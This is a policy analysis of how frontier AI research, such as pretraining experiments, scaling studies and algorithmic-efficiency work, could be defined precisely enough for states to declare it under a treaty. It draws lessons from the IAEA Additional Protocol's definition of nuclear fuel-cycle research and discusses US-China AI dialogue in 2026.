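# Which Kinds of Frontier AI Research Could Be Defined Tightly Enough for Treaty Declaration

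## Research declarations and the stages of AI development

A treaty declaration is a statement that a state must make to other states, or to an international body, about its own activities. Arms control relies heavily on such statements. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention declare the plants that make or use certain chemicals, and under New START, a nuclear arms treaty, Russia and the United States exchanged data on their missiles, bombers and launchers. An inspector can count or visit these. Research is harder to count, but declaring it has a precedent. States that have accepted the Additional Protocol, a supplement to their nuclear inspection agreements, must tell the International Atomic Energy Agency about certain research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if it involves no nuclear material.

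No treaty in force contains a similar duty for artificial intelligence. States that wanted one would have to define which research it covers in words that laboratories in Hangzhou and San Francisco would interpret the same way.

### Declaring, banning and licensing

Suppose a company plans to train a very large AI model. Under a ban, training the model is a violation. Under a licence, the company applies to its government and may start only once an official agrees. The United States handles some chip exports this way, and the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia processor that Chinese buyers can get through approved export licences, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Under a declaration, the company trains its model as planned and informs its government, which passes the information on. The company commits a violation if it stays silent or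 lies.

A treaty can combine the three. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, works from a draft international agreement that would halt the development of superintelligent AI. The agreement separates "controlled" research, which is open to monitoring, from "banned" research. A duty to declare fits controlled research best, and several of the 28 checking mechanisms that Scher catalogs already presuppose one. High-risk organizations would declare themselves, submit research plans in advance and keep records for inspectors. Scher deliberately leaves open which research belongs in either group, but much depends on that decision. For example, one mechanism is an AI reviewer that would screen a laboratory's code and report whether it implements a novel training algorithm, which would first require a definition of "novel".

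An overbroad declaration requirement does less harm than an overbroad ban, because it creates paperwork and makes the important reports hard to find but doesn't stop harmless work. However, its wording has to be clearer, because every laboratory must sort its own projects before any case has been disputed. The number of people doing the sorting could be large. Scher gives a range from thousands of researchers, counting the technical staff of the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting all software engineers and everyone employed at AI chip companies, and considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate.

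In return for declaring their research, states mainly get a baseline. Once a duty to declare exists, an undeclared project is itself a breach, and an inspector who finds one does not have to prove its purpose.

The main objection to declaring research is that it could reveal secrets. A large data center is difficult to hide, so its owner loses little by declaring it. But a training method may be valuable because competitors don't know it, and a detailed description would reveal it to them. A workable research declaration would therefore probably give the kind of work, its scale and its location, but not the method. Its usefulness would then depend mostly on how precisely the categories of work are named, since scale and location would do little to clarify a vague category.

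### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Like other modern AI models, it is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that together turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers make a frontier model in four broad stages.

**Small experiments.** Researchers train many models far smaller than the one they plan to build. They change one thing at a time, such as the arrangement of the network, the mix of training data or the rule for adjusting the weights, and compare how well the resulting models predict text they have not seen. Most ideas fail at this stage. Researchers test the rest in larger trials, because many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly, according to industry practitioners cited by Scher. Researchers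 also fit a curve to the results of runs at increasing sizes to forecast how the full-size model will perform, and they use it to choose the model's size and the amount of data.

**Pretraining.** Software splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and the software measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that error a little less likely next time. This repeats over trillions of tokens and can take thousands of chips weeks or months. The resulting model continues a text fluently but is not yet much use as an assistant.

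**Post-training** covers all training after pre-training. Developers show the model examples of good answers. They also give it tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems or programming exercises, score its attempts, and use the scores to adjust its weights. A developer may also train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, which cheaply passes on much of the larger model's ability.

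**Use.** The developer offers the finished model to customers and to its own staff. The weights normally stay fixed, but every answer takes computation. Some of the output is used in the early stages of developing the next model, as training data, code or experiments.

Six kinds of research are plausible candidates for a declaration, and they attach to this sequence at different points.

| Candidate category | What it consists of | Where it falls |
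|---|---|---|
| Large pretraining experiments | Trial runs of pretraining at a scale that informs a frontier model | Between small experiments and the main pretraining run |
| Scaling-law studies | Fitting formulas that predict performance from model size, data and compute | Small experiments, before the main run |
| Algorithmic efficiency research | Finding methods that reach the same performance with less compute | Mostly small experiments, with results that apply at every stage |
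| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Training a language model on the scores of its own attempts at tasks | Post-training |
| Distillation | Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) | Usually post-training, once a teacher exists |
| Automated AI research | AI systems doing much of the design, coding, running or judging of experiments | Begins with a model in use; the work may concern any stage |

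The stages of AI development can overlap in practice. A developer that mixes model-written text into its pretraining data is arguably distilling during pretraining. A coding model that tunes the next model's data mix is in use and running a small experiment at the same time. Any declaration tied to a named stage would have to account for cases like these.

### FLOP and the rule C = 6ND

The size of a training run is commonly measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and a run's training compute is the total number of these operations. FLOP per second measures how fast a chip works. An inventory of a country's chips and data centers therefore shows how much computing it could do, but not how much went into a particular training run.

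Nobody needs to count the operations one by one. For a standard language model a simple approximation comes close:

C = 6ND

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is there because training takes about six floating-point operations per parameter for each token.

- In the forward pass, the computer produces the model's prediction. Each parameter multiplies one incoming number, and the computer adds the product to a running total. That makes 2 operations.
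- In the backward pass, the computer traces the prediction error back through the network. For each parameter it works out how the error depends on the incoming number, which it needs for correcting the earlier layers, and how the error depends on the parameter itself, which it needs for the update. Each of these costs one multiplication and one addition, so the backward pass takes 4 operations.

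Six operations per parameter per token, times N parameters, times D tokens, gives the formula. Take a small model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^9) = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP

An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has a rated peak of about 10^15 operations per second. If it sustains 40% of that, one chip finishes this run in about three and a half days. The largest Llama 3 model, which Meta released in 2024, has roughly 400 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. For a run of that size, the same formula gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 300,000 times as much.

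The approximation leaves out some of the computation that models do on very long inputs. In "mixture-of-experts" models, only a fraction of the parameters handles each token, so N has to count only the active ones. When a model is only generating text, as it does in ordinary use and while attempting tasks in reinforcement learning, there is no backward pass, so it uses only about 2 operations per parameter per token. If a treaty set a FLOP threshold without specifying which operations count, honest laboratories would arrive at different totals for the same project.

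### Why chips and data centers leave a gap

Scher lists three main drivers of AI progress (compute, data and algorithms) and argues that controls on compute alone would let progress continue through the other two. Declarations that covered only chips and data centers would therefore miss some of this progress. For example, if researchers found a method that halved the compute needed for a given level of performance, the 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP run above would produce a model that previously required 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, but an inventory of hardware would show no change.

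Scher cites an analysis by Barnett (2025) of the hardware needed to develop the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Around half of them took less than the equivalent of eight H100 chips, which fit in one server, or around 10^21 FLOP by total computation. 10^21 FLOP is one part in 36,000 of a 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP training run. Scher regards eight-chip clusters as effectively undetectable and knows of no mechanism that could reliably find them all.

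This is good evidence that hardware declarations would miss a lot of relevant research, but weaker evidence that small-scale research is enough to move the frontier. Barnett's figure covers only ideas that made it into successful models, and a laboratory looking for new ideas also has to run the experiments that fail. Scher also cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the benefit of several of the most consequential innovations differs between small and large training scales. Researchers need larger runs to confirm such ideas, and larger runs are easier to notice. According to Scher, it is not publicly established how far a shortage of compute holds back frontier research.

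The case for declaring research as well as hardware is still sound, though nobody can say how large the gap is. The half that needed little compute is difficult for the drafter, because a FLOP threshold low enough to cover it would also cover a great many university projects, and a higher one would miss it.

### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have a dialogue and a planned channel for reporting incidents, but no public agreement between them so far obliges either country to declare AI research.

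During Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The first session took place in September as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Xi's state visit to the United States later that month, both governments announced a bilateral channel for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due no later than November.

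ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which match closely except in what they call the technology. The White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to use the American term. The difference is probably more political than substantive, but a research declaration would need far more agreement on vocabulary.

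The incident channel comes closest to a reporting duty, but it is still mostly undefined. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. In the same article, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution counted accidents and unexpected behavior during AI research among the possible incidents. The channel would therefore cover research only when something goes wrong, and a laboratory that doubled the efficiency of its training without mishap would have nothing to report.

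In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against illusions about their differences. Exchanging test methods would give each government a better idea of how the other examines finished models, but would not require either to disclose the research that went into them.

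Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, quoted Xi on the need to keep AI under human control (Rediff, 2026). No written statement released after the talks included the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar noted that neither government had explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also said he and Xi saw some minimal safeguards as positive. When asked what "minimal" would mean, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, from the Czech news site iDNES.cz.

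*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, gave 27 November as the date of the next dialogue session. Whether the session took place is unconfirmed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

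## How nuclear rules separate fuel-cycle research from physics and chemistry

After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons program. Part of it was close to sites that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was already inspecting (US Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2004). In 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved a template for the Additional Protocol, which gives the agency more information and access. By May 2017, 129 countries had brought a version of it into force (Kovacic, Cain et al., *Tools and Methodologies to Support Implementation of the IAEA's Additional Protocol*, 2017).

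### What the treaty text covers

Article 2.a.(i) of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997) requires a state to give the location and a general description of its "nuclear fuel cycle-related research and development activities not involving nuclear material". This covers research anywhere in the world that the state funds, specifically authorizes or controls, or that others do on its behalf. The state must submit its first declaration within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force and update it by 15 May each year.

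Article 18(a) defines fuel-cycle research as research "specifically related to any process or system development aspect of" one of seven items. Under Article 2.b.(i), the state has a weaker duty to report research in which it has no part. It must make "every reasonable effort" to do so, and only for three of the seven items.

| Item in Article 18(a) | What it involves | Reportable if purely private? |
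|---|---|---|
| Conversion of nuclear material | Changing its chemical form, for example into metal | No |
| Enrichment of nuclear material | Raising the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that most easily sustains a chain reaction | Yes |
| Nuclear fuel fabrication | Making fuel pellets and rods | No |
| Reactors | Running a controlled chain reaction, which also creates plutonium in the fuel | No |
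| Critical facilities | Running a chain reaction at very low power, usually to test arrangements of fuel | No |
| Reprocessing of nuclear fuel | Dissolving used fuel and separating out the plutonium and uranium | Yes |
| Processing of certain wastes | Separating elements from intermediate or high-level waste that contains plutonium, high enriched uranium or uranium-233 | Yes |

Under the same article, states need not report "theoretical or basic scientific research", or research on medical, agricultural, hydrological and industrial uses of radioactive isotopes, on health and environmental effects, or on improved maintenance.

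The clause covers research "not involving nuclear material" because states already had to report work with uranium and plutonium under their older inspection agreements. But engineers can develop some equipment to an advanced level before putting any uranium in it. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) gives the example of centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium. The clause therefore defines the research by its subject. An inspector can't settle a doubtful case by testing for uranium, since the research covered by the clause involves none.

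The IAEA reads "process or system development aspect" broadly, to include improvements to existing processes as well as work on new ones. It also includes the uranium-free parts of a project that uses uranium elsewhere.

The term "theoretical or basic scientific research" caused more trouble. The first version of the guidelines mostly repeated the treaty's words, and the IAEA and the states learned from experience that this was not enough. Under the 2004 version, a state should report research that would have a direct application if it succeeded, provided that application is at least partly directly related to developing one of the seven listed items. For example, a state should report a chemist's project to measure reaction rates for a new reprocessing method. It would not need to report similar work on recovering a medical isotope, because that application is not directly related to developing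 any of the listed items.

"Theoretical" here means without an intended application, and has little to do with whether anyone builds anything. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Additional Protocol and Nuclear Fuel Cycle-related Research and Development Activities* (2008), a bulletin for American companies and universities, lists "theoretical conceptual design" among the stages a reportable project may have reached, so work on an enrichment plant that exists only on paper can be reportable.

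### Why the definition works

The case for drawing the line this way has four premises.

1. The fuel cycle is a short list of industrial processes.
2. Each process has a known product or function, such as enriched uranium or separated plutonium.
3. A nuclear weapon needs material that has passed through some of these processes.
4. The list changes slowly.

If all four conditions hold, research on the listed processes could bring a state closer to weapon material, and a drafter can name that research without predicting which projects will matter.

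The third premise is the most important. Weapon material is either highly enriched uranium, which is made by enrichment, or plutonium, which forms in a reactor and has to be separated by reprocessing. The Senate committee said the spread of these two technologies had weakened the older inspection system. States must try to report private research only on these two technologies and the related processing of waste. Article 18(a) leaves out research on weapon design, but the omission is less serious than it sounds because a state cannot use a finished design without weapon material.

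An annex to the protocol lists equipment for enriching uranium with centrifuges, porous barriers, lasers, electromagnets and specially shaped nozzles. These methods have little in common as engineering, but they all raise the share of uranium-235, so the term "enrichment" covers them. It would also cover research on any new method that did the same.

The 1997 list of seven items has lasted so far. It reappears in the IAEA's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* (2005), which 13 European states brought into force in 2004, and in a checklist that Myanmar's atomic energy authority drew up for its own declarations (DAE Myanmar, 2018). The US Bureau of Industry and Security still includes fuel-cycle research without nuclear material among the activities that Americans must report.

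Nuclear rules can separate fuel-cycle research from physics and chemistry in large part because there are few physically possible ways to make a bomb. AI research has no agreed equivalent of the fuel cycle, so drafters of AI treaty wording have had to base their categories on something else.

### Laser isotope separation and laser physics

Isotopes are versions of the same element whose atoms differ slightly in mass and absorb slightly different colors of light. In atomic vapor laser isotope separation, operators vaporize a metal and tune lasers to colors that only one isotope absorbs. Atoms of that isotope lose an electron, and an electric field pulls them onto a collector. The method works on uranium and on several metals that have no part in the nuclear fuel cycle.

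Consider three projects with ytterbium, one of these metals:

- A physicist measures which colors ytterbium vapor absorbs, in order to improve a model of the atom. The work has no direct application, so it is basic research and the state need not report it.
- An engineer builds a system that separates ytterbium isotopes for medical use. The work has a direct application, but not to the fuel cycle, so again there is no report.
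- A team studies whether the engineer's system could enrich uranium. The state should report this, even if the team never touches a laser.

The guidelines include a sample entry from an imaginary country, Ruritania, that resembles the third project. In it, a government laboratory has begun to study whether a laser method developed for non-nuclear isotopes would work for uranium.

The definition gives an answer in all three cases, but the second and third projects may differ only in what the researchers intend. Jeffrey Eerkens, an expert on these methods, said that uranium-235 needs a different frequency but the same technology. Scientists who knew how to enrich ytterbium could therefore enrich uranium. His remark appears in *The South Korean Laser Isotope Separation Experience*, a study by ISIS, an American research institute that follows nuclear programs.

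Scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had been using laser separation on gadolinium, thallium and ytterbium when, in 2000, some of them tried it on uranium. They produced about 200 milligrams of uranium enriched to an average of around 10% uranium-235, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004). About 14 scientists took part, and South Korea said that only the institute's president had authorized the work. After dismantling the equipment, South Korea reused some of it in its non-nuclear program.

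The South Korean case shows how little can separate exempt research from enrichment. It doesn't show that Article 18(a) failed, because the breach was of South Korea's older agreement, which already required it to report the nuclear material. The government disclosed the experiments in August 2004, together with its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, and said it had discovered them that June. Preparing the declaration may have brought them to light, but the IAEA's report does not establish that.

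### Reactor simulation software

The IAEA's guidelines say that states should report simulations that address the development of a listed item, even though software has no obvious place on a list of industrial processes. In Ruritania's declaration, for example, a university is writing a program that calculates how fuel burns in a reactor and which radioactive products build up in it. The sponsors, a group of power companies and a ministry, want to get more energy out of each load of fuel without reducing safety margins. For this project, the answer to both of the IAEA's questions is clearly yes.

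A general program that tracks neutrons through matter is much harder to classify. Reactor designers use such programs, but so do people who design radiation shielding or plan some cancer treatments. If a mathematician makes the program run ten times faster, the work has direct applications, including reactor design, but two careful officials could disagree about whether it is "directly related" to developing reactors. A grant that names reactors as the purpose would probably make the work reportable. Without one, the better reading is that the mathematician has nothing to report, since otherwise most numerical work on neutrons would count.

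The university's programmers then find that existing data on how certain heavy atoms react with neutrons are not precise enough. The sponsors approve a side study, which may lead to new measurements, and Ruritania reports it in its next annual update as part of the reactor project. Such measurements are ordinary nuclear physics, and the state would not have to report them if another department took them only to add to scientific knowledge.

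### How much blur a declaration can tolerate

The core of each category must be clear, but the boundary can stay somewhat vague as long as declaring research unnecessarily does a state little harm. This is mostly the case under the Additional Protocol.

The IAEA asks for a general description of each project, not the details. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Form AP-4* requires a separate form for each private project. A company whose activities haven't changed since the previous year can file a short "no-changes" report. The treaty bars the IAEA from checking declarations "mechanistically or systematically". If something looks inconsistent, the agency must let the state explain before drawing a conclusion. A state that is unsure whether to report a project can ask the agency.

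A ban would force the mathematician with the faster neutron program to abandon the work or risk prosecution, instead of filing a form that may be unnecessary. In *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), US Secretary of State Colin Powell assured the president that the declarations were "of a general character" and that the protocol contained no disarmament undertakings. Senators would have read Article 18(a) very differently if it had barred American physicists from studying certain subjects.

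Over-reporting has drawbacks. Once a state has declared a research site, the IAEA may request access to it to resolve a question about the declaration, although the state can arrange the visit to protect commercial secrets. Over-reporting also creates more paperwork, and a rule of "if in doubt, report" would probably produce far more of it in AI than in fuel-cycle research.

A more serious objection is that doubtful cases still lead to disputes, and a dispute over an undeclared project quickly becomes an accusation of concealment. In February 2004, for example, Hassan Rowhani, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said Iran had not thought it necessary to tell the IAEA about its research on the P-2, an advanced centrifuge, the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported. He added that Iran was doing other nuclear research that it did not think it necessary to report either. The IAEA's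 board deplored the absence of the P-2 drawings, and of the related research and mechanical tests, from an October 2003 letter that was supposed to contain a complete history of Iran's centrifuge research, according to a document published by the Acronym Institute.

That letter was a separate undertaking, not a declaration under Article 2.a.(i). Even so, the P-2 is weak evidence against blurred definitions, because Article 18(a) clearly covers designing a centrifuge to enrich uranium. Governments will dispute even clear cases, and a good definition can at most make their arguments harder to sustain.

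South Korea is the more worrying example. The IAEA asked to visit its laser center in December 2002 and again in April 2003, before the country's Additional Protocol was in force. South Korea refused both times and continued to say that its laser research involved no nuclear material. The institute did have a real non-nuclear program, which gave it an innocent reason to own the lasers. An unclear definition of fuel-cycle research does serious harm mainly when states leave doubtful projects out of their declarations.

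States can reduce this problem by declaring doubtful cases and keeping a record of what they leave out. Kovacic and colleagues recommend that officials write down each decision that an activity is not declarable, partly so that they can answer questions about it years later. But the nuclear system also depends on an agency that states can consult and that can ask them for clarification. The United States and China have no such body for AI. Unless they created one, an AI research declaration would need a more precise definition than the one in Article 18(a).

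### Five tests for a research category

The strengths and weaknesses of the nuclear definition suggest five tests for any category of research that a treaty might require states to declare.

1. **Can the category be listed?** An official should be able to put it on a form and tick yes or no. Myanmar's checklist does this with Article 18(a), giving each of the seven items its own line and two boxes.

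2. **Would honest declarants apply it alike?** The definition has to survive translation and retelling. The European protocol has 11 equally authentic language versions. The American bulletin accidentally drops uranium-233 from the last item when it restates the definition, having included it a few paragraphs earlier. Article 18(a) is at its weakest on this test where safety meets maintenance. The guidelines make instruments for controlling a reactor reportable, and exempt a device that checks the pipes of its cooling system for damage. Plenty of sensors could fall under either description, and the IAEA concedes that states will sometimes have to use their judgment.

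3. **Can declarants apply it before they know the results?** A declaration is most useful while the work is going on. Ruritania reports its laser study when the work is "just beginning", because the aim is already uranium enrichment. The IAEA's first question allows for this by asking what the research would be good for if it succeeded. A category such as "research that makes enrichment much cheaper" would fail, since nobody could say whether a project belonged to it until the project was over.

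4. **Does it catch the right work?** A category can be over-inclusive, catching research that does not matter to the treaty, or under-inclusive, missing research that does. The narrower duty for private research is an attempt to limit over-inclusion. Ruritania declares its government-funded work on an oven for fuel pellets, but would not have to declare the same work by a company acting without any state involvement. The exemption for separating ytterbium isotopes carries the opposite risk, as South Korea found out.

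5. **Does it last as methods change?** "Enrichment" covers centrifuges and lasers equally well. Where the protocol has to be more specific about equipment, the details are in annexes, which the IAEA's board can amend on expert advice, with effect after four months. The seven research items are in the main text, where this shortcut does not apply. The drafters could afford to fix them there because they did not expect the fuel cycle to gain a new stage every few years.

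## Four ways to draw a line around AI research

AI research has no equivalent of the nuclear fuel cycle on which to base a definition, so existing texts define it by one of four things: how much computing a project needs, which method it uses, what it would achieve, or who carries it out. Most of these texts concern bans, export licences or company regulation, but a duty to declare research would need much the same wording.

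There is no standard definition for a treaty to copy. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that holding back progress for more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research, ideally aimed narrowly at work that raises general AI capabilities. Neither it nor Scher's paper on verification specifies the exact scope.

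Suppose a team wants to test a new rule for adjusting a model's weights. The trial would use eight H100 chips for three days, and the team hopes the rule will halve the compute needed to train a frontier model. Whether the team must report the trial depends on which kind of definition the treaty uses.

- Under a **scale-based** definition, it depends on the trial's compute. At 40% of the chips' rated peak, this comes to about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, so the team would report the trial if the threshold were 10^20 but not if it were 10^21.
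- Under a **technique-based** definition, it depends on whether rules for adjusting weights are on a list of methods.
- Under an **effect-based** definition, it depends on whether halving the compute would be a big enough gain.
- Under a **performer-based** definition, it depends on the team's employer. A large AI company might have to report a trial that a university would not.

Each kind does well on some of the five tests and badly on others.

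| Test | Scale | Technique | Effect | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can be listed | Yes | Yes | Only in general terms | Yes |
| Honest declarants apply it alike | With detailed counting rules | If the entries are narrow | Often not | With accounting rules |
| Works before results are known | Yes | Yes | Only if it asks about aims or expectations | Yes |
| Catches the right work | Misses important small experiments | Broad entries catch too much, narrow ones too little | Best aimed, but easily too broad | Misses small groups |
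| Lasts as methods change | Needs frequent updates | Needs frequent updates | Yes | Longer than a compute threshold |

### Scale: how much compute the work uses

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets out a draft treaty with two thresholds. States would prohibit AI systems that take more than 10^24 FLOP to develop, and developers of systems above 10^21 FLOP would have to show that they follow safety rules. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, uses 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP in its draft agreement. These thresholds apply to AI systems and training runs, but a treaty could use similar figures to define which experiments a state must declare.

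A compute threshold works well for research that doesn't have results yet. A laboratory has to reserve chips for an experiment, so it knows roughly how large the experiment will be. An official needs only one number and doesn't have to understand the method.

Honest laboratories could still arrive at different numbers. Miotti's treaty defines FLOP as "single-precision (32-bit) floating point operations", but developers now do most of their training arithmetic with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster. A literal reading would count very little of a modern training run. Laboratories would presumably convert their totals, but the treaty doesn't give a conversion rule.

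Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) list further difficulties in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. If a run fails and restarts from an earlier saved copy, a developer might count the repeated computation once or twice. It might also leave out the compute it spent on generating artificial training data, or on a new technique that turned out not to help. They think a law could settle all of these points, but in many ways, and jurisdictions could easily choose differently.

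Research raises another counting problem, because a project usually consists of many runs. A team that trains 200 small models at 10^20 FLOP each uses 2 × 10^22 FLOP in total, though no single run comes near 10^21. The team would have nothing to declare if the threshold applied to each run, but applying it to whole projects would require the treaty to define what counts as a project.

Scale is also an imperfect guide to importance. SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that it would almost certainly not have covered OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model trained to reason through problems before answering. Yet o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding when it came out in 2024.

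A fixed threshold also becomes less useful over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that now takes 10^24 FLOP would take about 3.7 × 10^22 in three years. Miotti's treaty calls its thresholds "imperfect proxies" and provides for a review at least once a year. Yearly revision is possible, but the parties would have to keep renegotiating a technical definition.

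### Technique: which method the work applies

In November 2018 the US Commerce Department asked the public for help in identifying "emerging technologies" that might need export controls. Its notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), listed 14 broad categories. The one for AI had 11 entries:

- neural networks and deep learning
- evolutionary and genetic computation
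- reinforcement learning
- computer vision
- expert systems
- speech and audio processing
- natural language processing
- planning
- audio and video manipulation
- AI cloud technologies
- AI chipsets

The list would be easy to turn into a declaration form that a researcher could fill in on the first day of a project, but nobody would learn much from the answers. The notice's example of natural language processing is machine translation, and its examples of neural networks include classification and time-series prediction, so a shop that forecasts its sales with a neural network would tick the same box as a frontier laboratory.

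Companies and universities objected to this breadth. Many argued that the technology was already in commercial use around the world, so controlling whole fields would hurt American firms without keeping it from anyone else. They asked for controls on specific items with a clear military use. The objection about harm to firms is weaker for a declaration, which would do much less commercial damage than an export licence. The number of reports that such broad fields would generate would be a more serious problem.

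The notice excluded "fundamental research", which in US export law roughly means research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret. This exemption depends on whether the researchers are free to publish, whereas the Additional Protocol's exemption for basic research depends on whether the work has a direct application. A company could therefore develop a new way of training frontier models and be exempt because it planned to publish the method. Other states could read the paper, which would reduce the loss of information, but they might have to wait until the work was finished.

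In January 2020 the Commerce Department controlled one kind of AI software, this time with extremely narrow wording. According to Thompson Hine's *BIS extends temporary export controls on geospatial artificial intelligence software* (2021), the control applied to programs built specifically to train a "deep convolutional neural network" to analyze satellite pictures, other geospatial images and point clouds automatically. A convolutional network is a type of AI model that scans an image with small filters that respond to patterns such as edges, and a point cloud is a set of measured points in three-dimensional space. Exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) justified the control by saying the software could provide a significant military or intelligence advantage.

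Two engineers would probably agree on whether a program met this definition. But the definition required a graphical interface for marking objects in an image, among other features, so a developer could escape the control by removing the interface. Later in 2020, Google researchers introduced the vision transformer, an image-recognition network that doesn't rely on convolution. On a literal reading, software for training one on the same satellite pictures would fall outside the definition.

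Article 18(a) names a result, enrichment, but the 2020 control named the machine. Its legal category was also temporary. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS amends regulations governing export and reexport of geospatial imaging software* (2020) describes it as a one-year holding classification for items officials have not yet placed elsewhere on the control list. Thompson Hine reported an extension to January 2022.

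A treaty body could keep a list of techniques current by adding new ones, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that dangerous algorithms would be hard to describe in advance, and that trying to do so could give valuable secrets to foreign adversaries. For example, if the United States proposed adding an unpublished training method, it would tell China that the method was worth trying. The list is therefore likely to contain mainly methods that are already well known.

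### Effect: what the research would achieve

An effect-based definition identifies research by its results instead of naming methods. Miotti's treaty defines an "algorithmic improvement" as an advance in AI algorithms, methodologies, architectures or techniques that either reduces the computing resources, data, time or cost required to develop advanced AI systems, or improves AI capabilities. This would cover the team's new rule for adjusting weights, the vision transformer, and methods nobody has thought of yet.

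It would also cover a great deal of ordinary work, since the definition sets no minimum size for an improvement. Its second half applies to all artificial intelligence, which the treaty defines to include any artificial system that learns from data and improves its performance, so a slight improvement to a spam filter would qualify. Miotti's treaty as drafted would not require anyone to declare that improvement, because none of its substantive duties uses the term "algorithmic improvement". But a drafter who copied the definition into a reporting clause would require declarations from most of the world's AI researchers.

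The phrase "lead to" would also let a laboratory wait for its results before deciding whether it had anything to declare, because an idea that fails doesn't lead to an improvement.

### Two versions of Article VIII

MIRI's draft agreement takes the effect-based approach further. Its Article VIII lists the research that states would have to either monitor or ban. One of the article's two versions is on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other, in the paper by Scher and colleagues, is narrower.

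| Subject | Book version | Paper version |
|---|---|---|
| General methods | Improvements to the methods used to create frontier models that would raise capability or the efficiency of AI development, deployment or use | Improvements to methods for training general-purpose AI that would "significantly" raise capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the compute required |
| Specific applications | No exemption in the article | Exempt if the work does not advance general cognitive capabilities |
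| Training spread over many sites | All distributed or decentralized methods, and methods optimized for consumer hardware | Methods that would enable the development of superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or that are specifically optimized to evade the compute thresholds |
| AI other than machine learning | All research | Only research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification |
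| AI chips | Advances in manufacturing, and more powerful or efficient designs | Same |

If an engineer rewrites some of a frontier laboratory's code so that its next model trains 1% faster, the book version treats the work as restricted research because it makes AI development more efficient. The book version could also cover a programmer who writes a rule-based system for tax advice, with no learning in it, because the system belongs to an AI paradigm other than machine learning. The paper version covers neither, and it makes clear that a hospital team improving a program that reads X-rays can normally carry on.

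The added words therefore exclude much of the research that the definition shouldn't cover, but they also make it somewhat less clear. The engineer knows that a 1% gain is not dramatic. But the article gives no figure or method of measurement, so the team that hopes to halve the compute for a frontier model cannot know whether that gain would count as dramatic.

Small improvements also add up. Ten improvements that each cut the compute needed by just over a tenth will together cut it to a third, which is a year's progress at the rate that Scher and colleagues cite. "Dramatically" is a poor description of any one of the ten. Yet the paper gives this steady progress as the first of its three reasons for restricting research, since it would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous. The second reason is sudden jumps, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language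 models. "Dramatically" describes the transformer well, since it is estimated to have cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

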